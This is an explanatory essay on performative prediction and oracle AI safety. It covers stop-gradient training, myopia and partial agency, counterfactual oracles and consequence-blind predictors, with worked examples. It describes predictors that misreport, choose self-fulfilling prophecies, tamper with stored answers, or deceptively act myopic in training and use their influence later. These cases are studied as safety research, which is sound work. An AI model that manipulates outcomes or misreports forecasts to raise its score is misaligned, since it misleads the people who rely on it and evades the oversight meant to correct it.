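*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that a single stable model may not exist when predictions have strong effects. Finding one can also be PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The paper therefore defines stability for a mixture, which is a random choice among several models. A mixture is stable if, on average, no single alternative would have had a noticeably lower loss on the data its models produced. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), natural algorithms such as online gradient descent reach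 stable mixtures, but the known guarantee requires them to deploy many models.

For an honest oracle, this is much weaker than it sounds. In the example with no stable forecast, suppose a forecaster alternates between 49% and 51%. The event always happens after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 51%. The average squared error is 0.260, and a constant forecast of 50% would have had 0.250 on the same outcomes, so the mixture is stable to within about 0.01 even though every forecast is wrong by 51 percentage points.

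Hardt's paper has a different remedy for strong effects, which also gives up accuracy. It adds a penalty on large predictions, a standard technique called regularization. Suppose a platform predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes videos with long predicted times. People would watch a video for 10 minutes if the platform predicted zero, and each predicted minute adds 1.5 more. Without the penalty, retraining from a prediction of 10 gives 25, then 47.5, and keeps growing. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty always makes retraining converge when predictions reinforce themselves like this. With a penalty of strength 3, the prediction settles at 4 minutes, and people then watch for 16.

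In Hardt's basic model, the predictions for all videos are off by the same factor, so the videos are still ranked correctly, which could be enough for a recommender. A correct ranking is no use for an oracle whose users want to know the actual probability. Oesterheld and colleagues reject regularization for this reason. A regularized score is no longer proper, so it would reward misreporting even when the forecast had no influence.

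These results also don't apply directly to real neural networks, whose loss is not convex in the weights. ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical*, a 2026 tutorial, says the strict assumptions narrow the range of problems the theory can handle. It suggests looking directly at the two parts of the gradient when the theorems don't apply. At a stable model the fit part is zero, and at an optimal one the two parts add up to zero. A developer could then check where a model has ended up without first proving that it would get there, although checking for an optimum requires an estimate of how people respond.

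### Which fixed point the newspaper reaches

In Oesterheld and colleagues' example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, and the slopes of the response function there are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. A learner trained with a stop-gradient can settle at 10% or 90%, where the slope is below 1, but at 60%, where it is above 1, even a tiny error grows. The following example shows two newspapers that retrain fully each round and whose first forecasts are ten points apart.

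| Round | Starts at 55% | Starts at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

The bank probably survives in the first newspaper's case and probably fails in the second's, even though both newspapers had the same training, score and readers. Both end up almost perfectly accurate. Small gradient steps lead to the same two outcomes, but more slowly.

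Developers can miss this if they stop retraining early. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, retraining reaches its limit only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice developers stop once the updates are small. When the forecast is 59.9%, the next update would be about 0.02 percentage points. A developer could easily mistake that for convergence, then find that the forecast has moved far from 59.9% after some more months of training.

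Without the stop-gradient, a learner that finds the best score predicts a run with 100% probability. The actual probability is then 94.6%, so the prediction scores 0.892 under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.82 for an accurate forecast of either 10% or 90%.

A learner that climbs the full gradient in small steps may not find this maximum, because there is a second, lower peak at a forecast of about 3%, where the real chance of a run is 8%. The dividing line between the two peaks is near 52%. If training starts at 55%, the influence term pushes the newspaper's forecast up until a run is nearly certain, while blocking the term brings the forecast down to 10%. If training starts at 65%, both learners end at forecasts that make a run probable, and the one with the term blocked reports the run's probability correctly.

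The stop-gradient makes the newspaper's predictions accurate and removes any reward for picking one fixed point over another. Choosing a better scoring rule doesn't remove that reward. Oesterheld and colleagues show that a score-maximiser restricted to fixed points would always choose an extreme one, such as the highest or lowest probability available, because every strictly proper score is higher on average at the extremes. This holds even for the rules specially designed to keep its reports close to accurate.

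But the newspaper's forecast still affects the bank, and where training starts can determine which fixed point the newspaper ends up at. A model that had learned from history that bank runs are rare would start by forecasting a low probability of a run and continue to do so, but one that started training during a banking crisis might not.

### Drift that nobody optimised for

So far the response function has stayed the same from round to round. But people form habits, and then the predictor and its audience can change each other over time.

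Suppose someone asks an assistant every morning where they will have lunch. The assistant predicts a 30% chance that they will go to the café on the corner. Hearing this reminds them of the café, and over the next few weeks they go there 40% of the time. The assistant raises its prediction to 40%, the café becomes a bit more of a habit, and they go half the time. A year later they eat there nearly every day.

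The assistant was trained only for accuracy, and each update moved its forecast towards what the person was doing. If it had mentioned a restaurant the person disliked, they would have stayed away, and the next update would have lowered its forecast for that restaurant. So training keeps the forecasts that work well as suggestions. Together, the assistant and the person behave rather like an optimiser for making the person's lunches predictable, although neither is trying to do this and no gradient rewards it.

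This isn't manipulation as defined at the start, because the assistant never chooses a forecast for its effects. That may not be very reassuring to someone worried about how predictors affect people's lives, since a forecast can have effects it wasn't chosen for.

A more capable assistant might foresee the drift. If it knows that mentioning the café will make a visit more likely, an accurate forecast has to include that effect, so the assistant will announce a higher number from the start. Some of the movement towards the fixed point then happens inside the predictor's computation instead of over months.

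Researchers call a setting *stateful* when tomorrow's data depend on today's data as well as on the model. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting to study the related problem of whether a model can generalise from a small group to everyone else when both react to its predictions. In one example, a company tests a routing app on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test group's reactions make the predictions come true, but the wider population's reactions make them false.

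That matters for stop-gradient training because a fixed point for one audience may not be a fixed point for another. Suppose the shortage office trains its forecast in one town and settles at an accurate 60%. It then publishes the forecast nationally, where supermarket chains also read it and order extra stock, so that f(p) = 0.5 − 0.3p. Announcing 60% now leads to a 32% chance of a shortage. Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on such errors and show that the more a model changes the people it learns from, the less it can reliably learn about them. They illustrate this with German labour-market records, where predictions of long-term unemployment determine who gets job training.

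### Regret and prediction markets

Methods other than gradient descent can also lead to fixed points. Treutlein and Hudson prove a similar result for *regret*, the amount by which a forecaster's total score falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is the total score of an expert who hears each forecast before making their own, and who knows how people will respond but not how the event will turn out. Both are scored on the outcome that follows the forecaster's announcement.

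The expert's best forecast is always f(p). If the shortage office announces 80% every week, the expert forecasts 68%, and its average squared error is 0.0144 lower than the office's. If the office announces 60%, the expert can't do better. Under mild conditions, a forecaster's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average error does. Both can go to zero even if the forecaster keeps moving between fixed points.

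The choice of benchmark has the same effect here as the stop-gradient. Treutlein and Hudson contrast this benchmark with the one in earlier research, which scored the expert on the outcomes its own forecasts would have caused. Under the earlier benchmark, the office would regret announcing 60%, because 80% would have scored 0.008 better. Only performatively optimal forecasts have no regret under that benchmark.

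Their other result concerns prediction markets. In their model, each trader submits a probability and receives a proper score, and the market publishes the average, weighted by capital. A trader with a tenth of the capital has a tenth of the influence on the event, so the reward for misreporting is about a tenth as large. In the shortage market, a sole trader announces 80%. With two traders with equal capital the equilibrium is 65%, with ten it is 60.7%, and with a hundred it is practically 60%.

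A single large trader can prevent this. If one trader has half the capital and many tiny traders share the rest, the market price is 62.3% but the real probability is 60.9%. The tiny traders all forecast 60.9%, so their forecasts are a better guide than the market price until everyone relies on them, at which point those forecasts influence the outcome instead. The analysis assumes that every trader knows the response function and forecasts only once. Treutlein and Hudson say it's unclear what happens when traders forecast repeatedly.

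### Why prefer a blocked predictor

A blocked predictor's forecast can still cause a bank to collapse, but Treutlein and Hudson give two reasons to use one. The first is that its predictions match its beliefs, which gives people better information for their decisions. An accurate forecast of 90% is more useful to them than a false claim of certainty.

Accuracy also makes it possible to arrange for a single, safe fixed point. In the bank example, a small change is enough. Suppose the newspaper withholds its forecast on a random 5% of days, and the chance of a run on those days is 10%. If training pools the outcomes of all days, the response function in training becomes 0.95 f(p) + 0.005. The fixed points at 60% and 90% disappear, and a blocked learner goes to 10% from any starting point. An unblocked learner with the same response function would still misreport, because its best announcement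 is about 3%, which would make the real chance of a run about 8%. This method requires knowing the response function fairly well, which nobody would for a new kind of forecast.

Their second reason is that the AI doesn't optimise its choice of fixed point. Which one it reaches depends on something arbitrary, like the initial weights. The result can be bad, as it is for the newspaper that starts at 65%. But a strong optimiser with a goal that people don't share would search for the fixed point that best serves that goal, including ones that no random start would reach. An arbitrary choice is probably fine if most fixed points are harmless, but it helps very little if nearly all of them are bad.

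Treutlein and Hudson warn that a predictor with a stop-gradient may still optimise outcomes to find a fixed point. Suppose a forecaster publishes a price for a company's shares, and traders always sell until the price is 10% below the forecast. The only forecast that can come true is zero. With full retraining, a forecast of $100 becomes $90, then $81, and after ten rounds it is about $35, so people would have time to notice and switch the forecaster off. But a capable predictor that worked out the fixed point itself would forecast zero on the first day.

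The predictor would do so without preferring a worthless company to a healthy one. It needs a forecast that stays accurate after publication, and to find one it has to work out how different forecasts would affect the world. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

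## Myopia and partial agency: judging each prediction on its own result

Most of the forecasts discussed so far affect only the event they are about. A forecaster that answers a series of questions can also gain by giving a worse answer to one question to make a later one easier. Myopic training is meant to prevent this.

Suppose the chance of a shortage is normally 30% each week. If the office announces 40% or more, supermarkets order extra stock, which arrives too late to affect the forecast week but cuts the next week's chance to 5%. An office that always announces 30% has an average squared error of 0.21. One that alternates between announcing 50% and 5% has average squared errors of 0.25 and 0.0475 in those weeks, or about 0.149 overall. Each exaggeration raises the average error by 0.04 in its own week and lowers it by 0.1625 in the next.

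### Why the later gain doesn't reinforce its cause

Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* (2019) argues that ordinary training on predictions mostly doesn't teach a network to exaggerate one week's forecast to make the next week easier to predict. When the easy week comes, training treats the extra stock as given and adjusts the weights only to improve that week's forecast. It doesn't strengthen the weights that produced the exaggeration for having led to the extra stock, but it does weaken them for the error in the previous week's forecast.

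If each update moves the ordinary-week forecast a fifth of the way to the true probability, the forecast goes from 50% to 46%, 42.8%, 40.2% and then 38.2%. After four updates, the supermarkets stop ordering extra stock and the easy weeks end. The training lowered the expected error of every forecast it adjusted, but it raised the office's average error from 0.149 to about 0.21.

Reinforcement learning can behave differently because it can credit an action with later rewards. If training adds the next week's score to each forecast's own score, announcing 50% gets a total of −0.2975 and announcing 30% gets −0.42, so training would reinforce the exaggerated forecast of 50%.

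Demski's argument can fail if the same weights both cause the change and exploit it. Suppose one weight, c, sets the forecast to 30 + 20c percent in ordinary weeks and 30 − 25c percent in well-stocked ones. At c = 1, the office announces 50% and then 5%. The slope of the loss with respect to c is 0.08c in ordinary weeks, which pushes c down, and −0.125(1 − c) in well-stocked weeks, which pushes it up. The two cancel at c ≈ 0.61. The office then announces 42% in ordinary weeks, which is still high enough to make the supermarkets add stock. The exaggeration therefore persists even though no gradient passes through the supermarkets' response.

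Demski thinks such an arrangement is fragile, because other weights can improve the forecast in well-stocked weeks without making it worse in ordinary ones. For example, a second weight, d, could lower the forecast by 25d points in well-stocked weeks and do nothing in ordinary ones. Well-stocked weeks would then push c and d up equally, but ordinary weeks would push only c down. As d takes over predicting the well-stocked weeks, c falls until the forecast drops below 40% and the orders stop. After that, nothing raises c, and it shrinks to zero. Demski calls patterns like d parasites on the manipulative strategy.

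### The same argument for competing hypotheses

The argument applies beyond neural networks. In a reply to a comment, Demski applies it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis. Each hypothesis gains weight according to how well it predicted, regardless of how much it influenced the published forecast.

For example, suppose the office averages two hypotheses, weighted by how probable it thinks each is. The exaggerating hypothesis gives 50% in ordinary weeks and the other gives 30%, while both give 5% in well-stocked weeks. If the exaggerating hypothesis starts with 90% of the weight, the office announces 48% and the supermarkets order extra. Both hypotheses predict the resulting well-stocked week equally well, so their weights don't change. In ordinary weeks the exaggerating hypothesis loses weight, and after about 27 of them the weights are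 typically equal. The published forecast is then 40%, and if the exaggerating hypothesis loses any more weight, the supermarkets stop ordering extra.

This relies on the other hypotheses being able to predict the changed world. Demski later described a case where they can't. In it, each hypothesis can also write messages to a diagnostic log that people read and act on. A hypothesis would gain no advantage from a message that made the world easier for all of them to predict, but it would gain a large one from a message that caused an event only it had considered likely. If it gave the event a 90% chance and the others gave it 10%, its weight relative to theirs would rise ninefold when the event happened. Hypotheses that make the world harder for the others to predict could end up dominating the predictor.

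It's less clear how far this applies to gradient descent, which adjusts a single network and doesn't keep a list of rival hypotheses. Demski described the original argument as "very rough intuitions" and left open whether anyone could formalise it. The calculations with c and d show that the argument can work in a tiny model, but a large network may have many weights that affect both kinds of week.

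### Partial agency

*Partial agency* is Demski's term for optimising through some channels of influence but not others. The shortage office's weights affect its total loss through the accuracy of each forecast and through the stock that earlier forecasts caused. Training each forecast on its own result optimises only through accuracy, while a full agent would use both channels.

Demski gives the game of chicken as another example. Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses. If other drivers know how often someone goes straight, that driver can win by going straight more often, because the others will swerve. A Nash equilibrium leaves out this influence on the other drivers, since each player chooses the best reply to the other's strategy while treating that strategy as fixed. Players who learned only from the result of each round would also fail to take it into account.

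The same is true of ordinary belief. If someone believes it's raining and it isn't, they should change the belief rather than try to change the weather. A measure of the mismatch between the belief and the weather doesn't specify which should change. Demski thinks partial agency is what we want here, and that even an agent with ambitious goals needs a part that works this way.

Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) explains why learning to predict is easier than learning to act. After a shortage, the office can calculate the score of every forecast it might have made, so it knows that a higher one would have been better. Someone who acts learns only what followed the action they took, perhaps much later, and has to work out which of their past actions to credit.

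That calculation holds the outcome fixed, so the easy feedback that predictors get has a stop-gradient built in.

### How much each decision values each score

Demski also tried to define myopia formally. Let r_i be the score of prediction i, and let f_n(i) be the weight that decision n places on it. Decision n then tries to maximise the sum of f_n(i) r_i over all i. Different weights describe different kinds of forecaster:

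- *Absolute myopia*: f_n(i) = 1 if i = n, and 0 otherwise. Each prediction counts only its own score.
- *Episodic myopia*: f_n(i) = 1 if n and i belong to the same episode, and 0 otherwise. An episode is a stretch of activity that training treats as self-contained, such as one game of chess.
- *Exponential discounting*: f_n(i) = c^(i − n) for current and later scores, with c below 1. If c is 0.5, each week counts half as much as the one before.
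- *Hyperbolic discounting*: for example, f_n(i) = 1/(1 + i − n) for current and later scores.

Even a small weight on later scores can give a predictor a reason to manipulate outcomes. The shortage office needs to announce only 40% to trigger an order, which raises its expected error by 0.01 that week and lowers it by 0.1625 the next. Exaggerating therefore improves its weighted total score if the next week's score has a weight above about 0.06.

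Demski suggests calling an objective myopic if different decisions trade one score against another at different rates. Hyperbolic discounting has this property. In week 1, the score for week 4 counts three quarters as much as the score for week 3, but by week 3 it counts only half as much. With exponential discounting the ratio never changes, so the objective isn't myopic, however steep the discount. The definition is a little awkward for predictors, because an exponential discounter with c close to zero behaves almost exactly like an absolutely myopic one.

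Absolute myopia counts as myopic on this definition. In week 1 the office cares only about that week's error, and in week 2 only about week 2's. It therefore doesn't exaggerate in week 1, even though the exaggeration would have lowered its total error by reducing week 2's error more than it raised week 1's.

### Independent episodes are a different thing

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested in the comments on *Partial Agency* that partial agency arises because learning algorithms usually assume their data points are independent samples from the same source. An algorithm that treats each question and answer as a separate sample cannot represent the first answer affecting the second question, so its gradients don't reward using that effect. Shah extended this explanation to reinforcement learning, which usually treats whole episodes as independent.

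Demski at first agreed, then decided that independence was irrelevant. If episodes are independent, nothing done in one can help in another, so even a forecaster that cared about its total score would treat each episode separately. Myopia matters when a forecaster could gain in other episodes but doesn't try to. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume independence and uses its entire history, yet Demski argues that it doesn't systematically learn to manipulate its later questions.

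A myopic predictor can therefore still use past data. The shortage office, for example, can use ten years of records to make this week's forecast without considering how that forecast will affect next week's.

Developers can get this wrong by dividing training into episodes and assuming that nothing carries over between them. If the supermarkets' extra stock does carry over, the episodes aren't independent, and a forecaster that gives weight to results in later episodes would have a reason to exaggerate. The office also has the full incentive to exaggerate if training puts a year of weekly forecasts into one episode and rewards each forecast with the year's total score, because f_n(i) is then 1 for every pair of weeks in that year.

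### The gap inside a single question

Absolute myopia prevents a forecaster from sacrificing its score on one prediction to improve its score on another, but it allows any influence that raises the current score. Demski pointed out that a forecaster can therefore pick whichever self-fulfilling prediction is most convenient.

The score-maximisers in the earlier examples, such as the shortage office that announced 80% and the newspaper that announced a bank run as certain, were all absolutely myopic. Each maximised only its current score, so f_n(i) = 0 whenever i differs from n.

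Advice about a decision creates the same problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* considers an expert who predicts what each available action would lead to and a client who uses those predictions to choose. Suppose project A would succeed with probability 60% and project B with probability 5%, and only the prediction for the chosen project is scored. If the expert is honest, the client chooses A and the expert's expected quadratic score is 0.52. If the expert says that A is sure to fail, the client chooses B and the expert's expected score is 0.905, so the expert gains by lying about this one decision even though no later score is involved.

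Wei Dai raised a more extreme case in the comments on *Partial Agency*. A very capable model could lower its current loss by exploiting a flaw in the computer that stores the correct answer and changing that answer to match its own. This would also be myopic. Evan Hubinger, whose work on myopia had prompted the essay, thought a model was unlikely to acquire a goal so complicated to represent. Demski accepted that myopia might be a weaker condition than optimising only by fitting beliefs to the world.

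Changing the weights f_n(i) can't close this gap, because a predictor must give weight to its own score to have any incentive to be accurate. Demski considered a broader definition, under which a predictor is myopic if it does not make some changes that would improve at least one score and worsen none. Picking the convenient prophecy is such a change, so a predictor that never does it would count as myopic. But the definition is hard to turn into a training method because it describes what the predictor fails to do without specifying what it optimises.

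### A goal about outputs

Hubinger wanted something stricter, and in a reply to Demski he distinguished goals about the state of the world, the system's own experience, and its output. He thought a goal about the world too easily turns into full agency. A goal about its own experience might lead a system to gather resources and run simulations of itself having that experience. He therefore wanted a goal that depends only on the output, not on what the output will cause. A system with such a goal would be *consequence-blind*, meaning that it chooses its predictions without considering any of their effects.

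Demski objected that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs: calculate how good the world would be after each possible output, and give the output that value. The shortage forecast with the response function f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p shows how easily this happens. Substituting it into the expected score gives

S(p, f(p)) = −0.2p² + 0.32p − 0.36.

The only variable in this formula is the announcement p; it has no terms for shoppers, shelves or shortages. But its value is highest at p = 0.8, so a system that maximised it would make the same forecast as one that tried to cause shortages to raise its score.

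Demski suggested that Hubinger must mean a sufficiently simple goal about outputs. Hubinger agreed with the objection but didn't think simplicity was the right test, and the formula above supports his view, since it is very simple. He proposed instead that the goal should be a function of the output that doesn't go through the output's consequences. That rules out the formula because its coefficients came from the shoppers' behaviour. It also means that one has to know how the system arrived at its outputs, not just which outputs the goal favours, to tell whether the goal qualifies.

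*Open Problems with Myopia* reaches a similar conclusion about behaviour. Any sequence of actions perfectly serves some myopic goal, so knowing that a system is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe. The essay distinguishes *myopic training*, which judges each action on its immediate reward, from *myopic cognition*, which concerns how the trained system thinks. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it. In the comments, Hubinger doubted that behavioural incentives alone could produce myopic cognition without a better understanding of the kinds of models that training tends to favour. He expected developers to need incentives that act on the model's internal workings.

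Even a system that cares only about its current reward may act as if it cared about the future. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned the same way and so made the same choice. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, leaving it with −9 points instead of the zero it would get by refraining. It can therefore decline to press for the sake of its current reward alone.

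Uncertainty about the time can have a similar effect. If the 10-point penalty falls on every episode after the thousandth, an agent that thinks there is more than a 10% chance of being in one of those episodes won't press the button. Myopic training would still push against this until training ends, because agents that don't press score one point less in the episode being judged.

The essay's tentative remedy is a deliberately limited "dumb decision theory", under which an agent would never cooperate with copies of itself or wonder which episode it was in. Causal decision theory already meets several of the requirements, but an agent using it would have reason to replace it, since other decision theories do better on some of the problems the agent would face.

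### Does learning produce partial agents by default?

Demski's *Partial Agency* tentatively concludes that selection processes produce partial agency by default. The essay argues that a system learns by doing roughly the same thing many times and getting feedback, which means dividing its experience into episodes or giving less weight to distant results. Demski knew of no learning set-up that rewarded full agency. Before writing the essay, Demski had mostly expected full agency in the long run, because an agent can usually do better by using a channel that others ignore. Attempts to build partial agents therefore seemed to be working against immense pressure.

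Evolution is one of Demski's examples. A gene can spread by helping its carriers reproduce or by making everyone else reproduce less. A gene that made the air slightly poisonous, but less so for its carriers, could spread even while the species declined. Evolution favours genes that do better than their rivals at the time, and doesn't reliably maximise the number of descendants or anything else.

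Hubinger replied that training could still select a full agent if the agent behaved myopically during training, either because it discounted the future or because it was being deceptive. He also thought full agency might be simpler to represent, since optimising something through every channel is a more natural rule than optimising it through only some, and learning processes tend to favour simple rules. Demski accepted that manipulative models might be common early in training for this reason, but argued that they would eventually lose if training penalised manipulation.

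Shah objected that a capable model trying to maximise some simple function of the whole history of the universe could work out by reasoning which channels its training had ignored, and start using them. Shah also thought that any kind of partial agency would handicap a powerful system too much, or wouldn't work at all. Demski's answer was limited to cases where "the rules of the game remain intact", and an intelligent organism can change those rules, as humans have done with evolution.

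In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski went further and conjectured that no learning scheme rewards full agency, on the grounds that learning to act always requires a model of actions' consequences and that relying on a model always brings some kind of myopia. Shah offered REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, as a counterexample. When a reward arrives, the method can reinforce all earlier actions, giving older ones less weight. Many of those actions will have had nothing to do with the reward, but these errors average out over time. Demski largely conceded that this assigns credit without a model, but suspected that it might still need an environment that keeps returning to similar situations.

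Much of this disagreement is between claims about training and claims about the trained model. Demski's case is strongest as a claim about what training rewards when it scores each prediction separately and nothing else selects between models. Hubinger and Shah were mainly worried about what a model trained this way might optimise internally, a question Demski never claimed to have settled. If Hubinger and Shah are right, a predictor could make thousands of honest forecasts in training because honesty scored well each time, then use its influence once it had something to gain. But their argument doesn't show that a network trained only to predict will acquire a goal about the history of the universe.

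### What each restriction blocks

In a reply to John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Demski listed ways a prediction system could go wrong, distinguishing several kinds of influence. A predictor might accept worse scores now for better ones later. It might strategically choose self-fulfilling prophecies to score well on individual questions, which is compatible with myopia. Or it might tend to make self-fulfilling prophecies without any strategy.

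Demski added that it matters whether a predictor explicitly searches for fixed points. A predictor that does has to choose among them somehow, even if only at random, and that choice gives it a way to steer the world. A stop-gradient doesn't rule out such a search, as the share-price example showed. A consequence-blind predictor couldn't search for fixed points, so its forecasts might be inaccurate whenever people reacted to them.

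The table compares the three restrictions, assuming the trained predictor really has the property in question. In the stop-gradient column, the stop-gradient is applied to the outcome of the current question.

| Kind of influence | Stop-gradient | Absolute myopia | Consequence-blindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a worse answer now to make a later question easier | Blocked only if training also treats later questions and outcomes as constants | Blocked | Blocked |
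| Misreporting to make the current outcome more predictable | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Choosing the fixed point with the best score | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Working out how people will react in order to find an accurate forecast | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Changing people's behaviour without choosing the forecast for that effect | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

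## Training on outcomes the prediction could not affect

Developers can also remove the influence term by training only on outcomes that the prediction could not affect. Past events are the easiest source of such outcomes. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses *postdiction* to mean guessing something that is already settled, such as the answer at the back of a book. Most of what people call predictive training is postdiction. When a language model learns to guess the next word of a document, somebody typically wrote that word years earlier, so the guess cannot change it.

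This protection fails if people act on the predictions before the outcomes arrive. Byrnes imagines a learner that receives stock prices as they come in, while its developers secretly watch its predictions. When it predicts that a stock will rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing, because they don't like betting against stocks. Predictions of a rise therefore come true more often than predictions of a fall, and the learner gradually stops predicting falls. Byrnes suggests that the developers either stop trading on the predictions or give the learner information about their trades, so that it can attribute the price rises to their purchases.

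### Hiding the forecast until the outcome is known

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to train on live questions as well. Their *counterfactual oracle* works like this:

1. The developers ask a question whose answer an automatic system can check later, such as whether the shops will run out next week.
2. The oracle makes its forecast. Before anyone reads it, a random draw decides whether to hide it.
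3. Most of the time, say in 95% of weeks, the draw lets the forecast through. The developers shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the forecast.
4. In the other 5% of weeks, nobody ever reads the forecast. The automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule, and the oracle learns from that score.

Let q₀ be the chance of a shortage in a week when nobody sees a forecast. The oracle's expected reward is 0.05 × S(p, q₀). Because q₀ doesn't depend on p, there is no influence term, and the best forecast is q₀.

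That forecast is usually wrong once people read it. Suppose q₀ is 40%, and the response to a published forecast is f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p as before. The oracle learns to forecast 40%, but publishing that forecast raises the chance of a shortage to 52%. More training won't remove the error, because the oracle is never trained on a week in which its forecast was public.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this error with a small network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast stayed hidden, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If it became public, a company made 70% of its hidden-forecast profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public forecast of 6, and the only accurate public forecast for it was 10.5. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on public ones did not. Even a perfectly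 trained network's public forecasts would underestimate the profit of every profitable company, with a mean squared error of about 19.

The method is also slow. An office that hides 5% of its weekly forecasts gets 26 training outcomes in ten years, and an estimate of a 40% chance from 26 outcomes has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points. Hiding more forecasts speeds up learning but leaves people without a forecast more often. Asking many questions under the same draw helps, because the oracle's reward can be the sum of their scores. Some questions also need extra work when the answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment even when the answer stays hidden.

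### Several models fit the same data

If no forecast in the training data affected its outcome, training neither rewards nor penalises a model for using its influence. Hudson and Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argue that the data therefore don't determine how a model will behave once people read its forecasts. Models with identical training loss can later give different answers to the same question.

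Suppose a network trains on ten years of records from before the shortage office published anything. In those records, 40% of weeks like the coming one had a shortage. The network has also learned from news and economics texts how shoppers react to forecasts. The table shows three networks that would all have predicted 40% in training.

| What the network reports | Published forecast | Chance of a shortage |
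|---|---|---|
| The probability if nobody reads the forecast | 40% | 52% |
| A probability that is still accurate after publication | 60% | 60% |
| The number with the best expected score | 80% | 68% |

Networks could also differ in how they treat later questions. One might maximise its total accuracy over every question it will ever answer, and so score better with a rapid stream of easy questions. Another might minimise its total error, and so score better if people stopped asking it questions. During training, neither could affect which questions came next, so both would be indistinguishable from a myopic network.

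Predictors could also differ in whether they aim for the best expected score when they make a forecast or the best score once the event is over. The second aim gives a predictor a reason to make its old forecasts come true. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, the AI safety organisation LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game. Similarly, a shortage office that predicted a shortage on Monday could try to cause it on Wednesday by issuing an alarming forecast about deliveries.

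Hudson and Treutlein think training is more likely to produce a network that reports its probabilities truthfully than one that maximises its score. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also calculate what to announce, and in training that extra calculation never changes the answer. This is a reason to expect 60% rather than 80%, but it doesn't help decide between 40% and 60%.

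Hidden-prediction training does settle that. Most forecasts are published, and the network can't tell in advance which ones the draw will hide, so it would have good reason to expect any given forecast to be read. But if it forecast 60% for that reason, it would score badly in the hidden weeks, when the real chance is 40%. Training therefore pushes it to answer as if nobody will read the forecast, even when somebody almost certainly will. However, a network can output 40% for different reasons, and the reason matters once it can use its answers for something else.

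### Counterfactual predictors and consequence-blind ones

A *counterfactual* predictor forecasts a world that its forecast can't influence. A *consequence-blind* one, as before, chooses what to say without considering any effects of saying it. So the first term describes what the forecast is about, and the second describes how the predictor arrives at it. Hudson and Treutlein discuss all four combinations:

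- *Counterfactual and consequence-aware*: someone asks a person whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The answer is about a fictional world, but the person may pick the one that will impress their friends. Similarly, a predictor could distort its forecast of the unread week so that people ask it easier questions later.
- *Counterfactual and consequence-blind*: the predictor says 40% because that is the chance in an unread week, and its readers don't enter the calculation at all.
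- *Factual and consequence-aware*: the predictor forecasts the real world and takes its own effect into account. The newspaper that announces a bank run because a near-certain run scores well is an example.
- *Factual and consequence-blind*: the predictor has an accurate picture of the real world, including the computer it runs on, but doesn't treat that computer's output as its own choice. It predicts what "the office's computer" will announce and how shoppers will react.

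The last of these can still end up at a fixed point. To predict the computer's announcement, the predictor has to model a copy of itself, which models another copy, and so on. If it follows this chain far enough, it may arrive at 60% without comparing possible forecasts of its own. In the bank example it could arrive at 10% or 90%, and nobody would know beforehand which. The predictor could avoid this chain by assuming that the announcement comes from a much simpler program. If that program always outputs 30%, the predictor's own forecast is f(0.3), or 48%. This gives a single answer without a search for fixed points, but somebody has to choose the simple program, and publishing 48% makes the real chance about 55%.

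Hudson and Treutlein conclude that having an oracle predict a counterfactual world makes it safer only to the extent that doing so also makes it consequence-blind. Hidden-prediction training sets the predictor's task without limiting its knowledge, so the predictor may still know that people will read most of its forecasts. An oracle without this knowledge would be safer but very hard to make. Developers would have to find and delete the knowledge inside the network, or remove every hint of it from the training data, perhaps including the fact that machines can make predictions.

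### What the predictor counts as an effect

A decision theory is a rule for evaluating choices, and it determines which effects a consequence-aware predictor takes into account. With a *causal* decision theory, the shortage office would consider how shoppers react to its forecast. With an *acausal* one, it would also consider what its choice implies about the choices of copies of itself and similar systems. Hudson and Treutlein equate consequence-blindness with a *lonely* causal decision theory, which ignores both acausal connections and any effect that passes through other agents. A forecast affects the world only through the people or machines that read it, so a predictor using this theory would ignore all of its forecast's effects.

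Acausal reasoning can undo the benefits of myopia. In the earlier example, a forecast of 40% or more made supermarkets order extra stock, which cut the next week's chance of a shortage from 30% to 5%. Suppose the office cares only about this week's error and can't see whether extra stock has arrived. A causal forecaster treats last week's forecast as settled and has no reason to exaggerate. An acausal forecaster may reason, like the agent with the button, that its predecessor made the same choice, so if it says 40% now, last week's forecast was probably 40% too. It then exaggerates, because always saying 40% gives an average squared error of 0.17, compared with 0.21 for always saying 30%.

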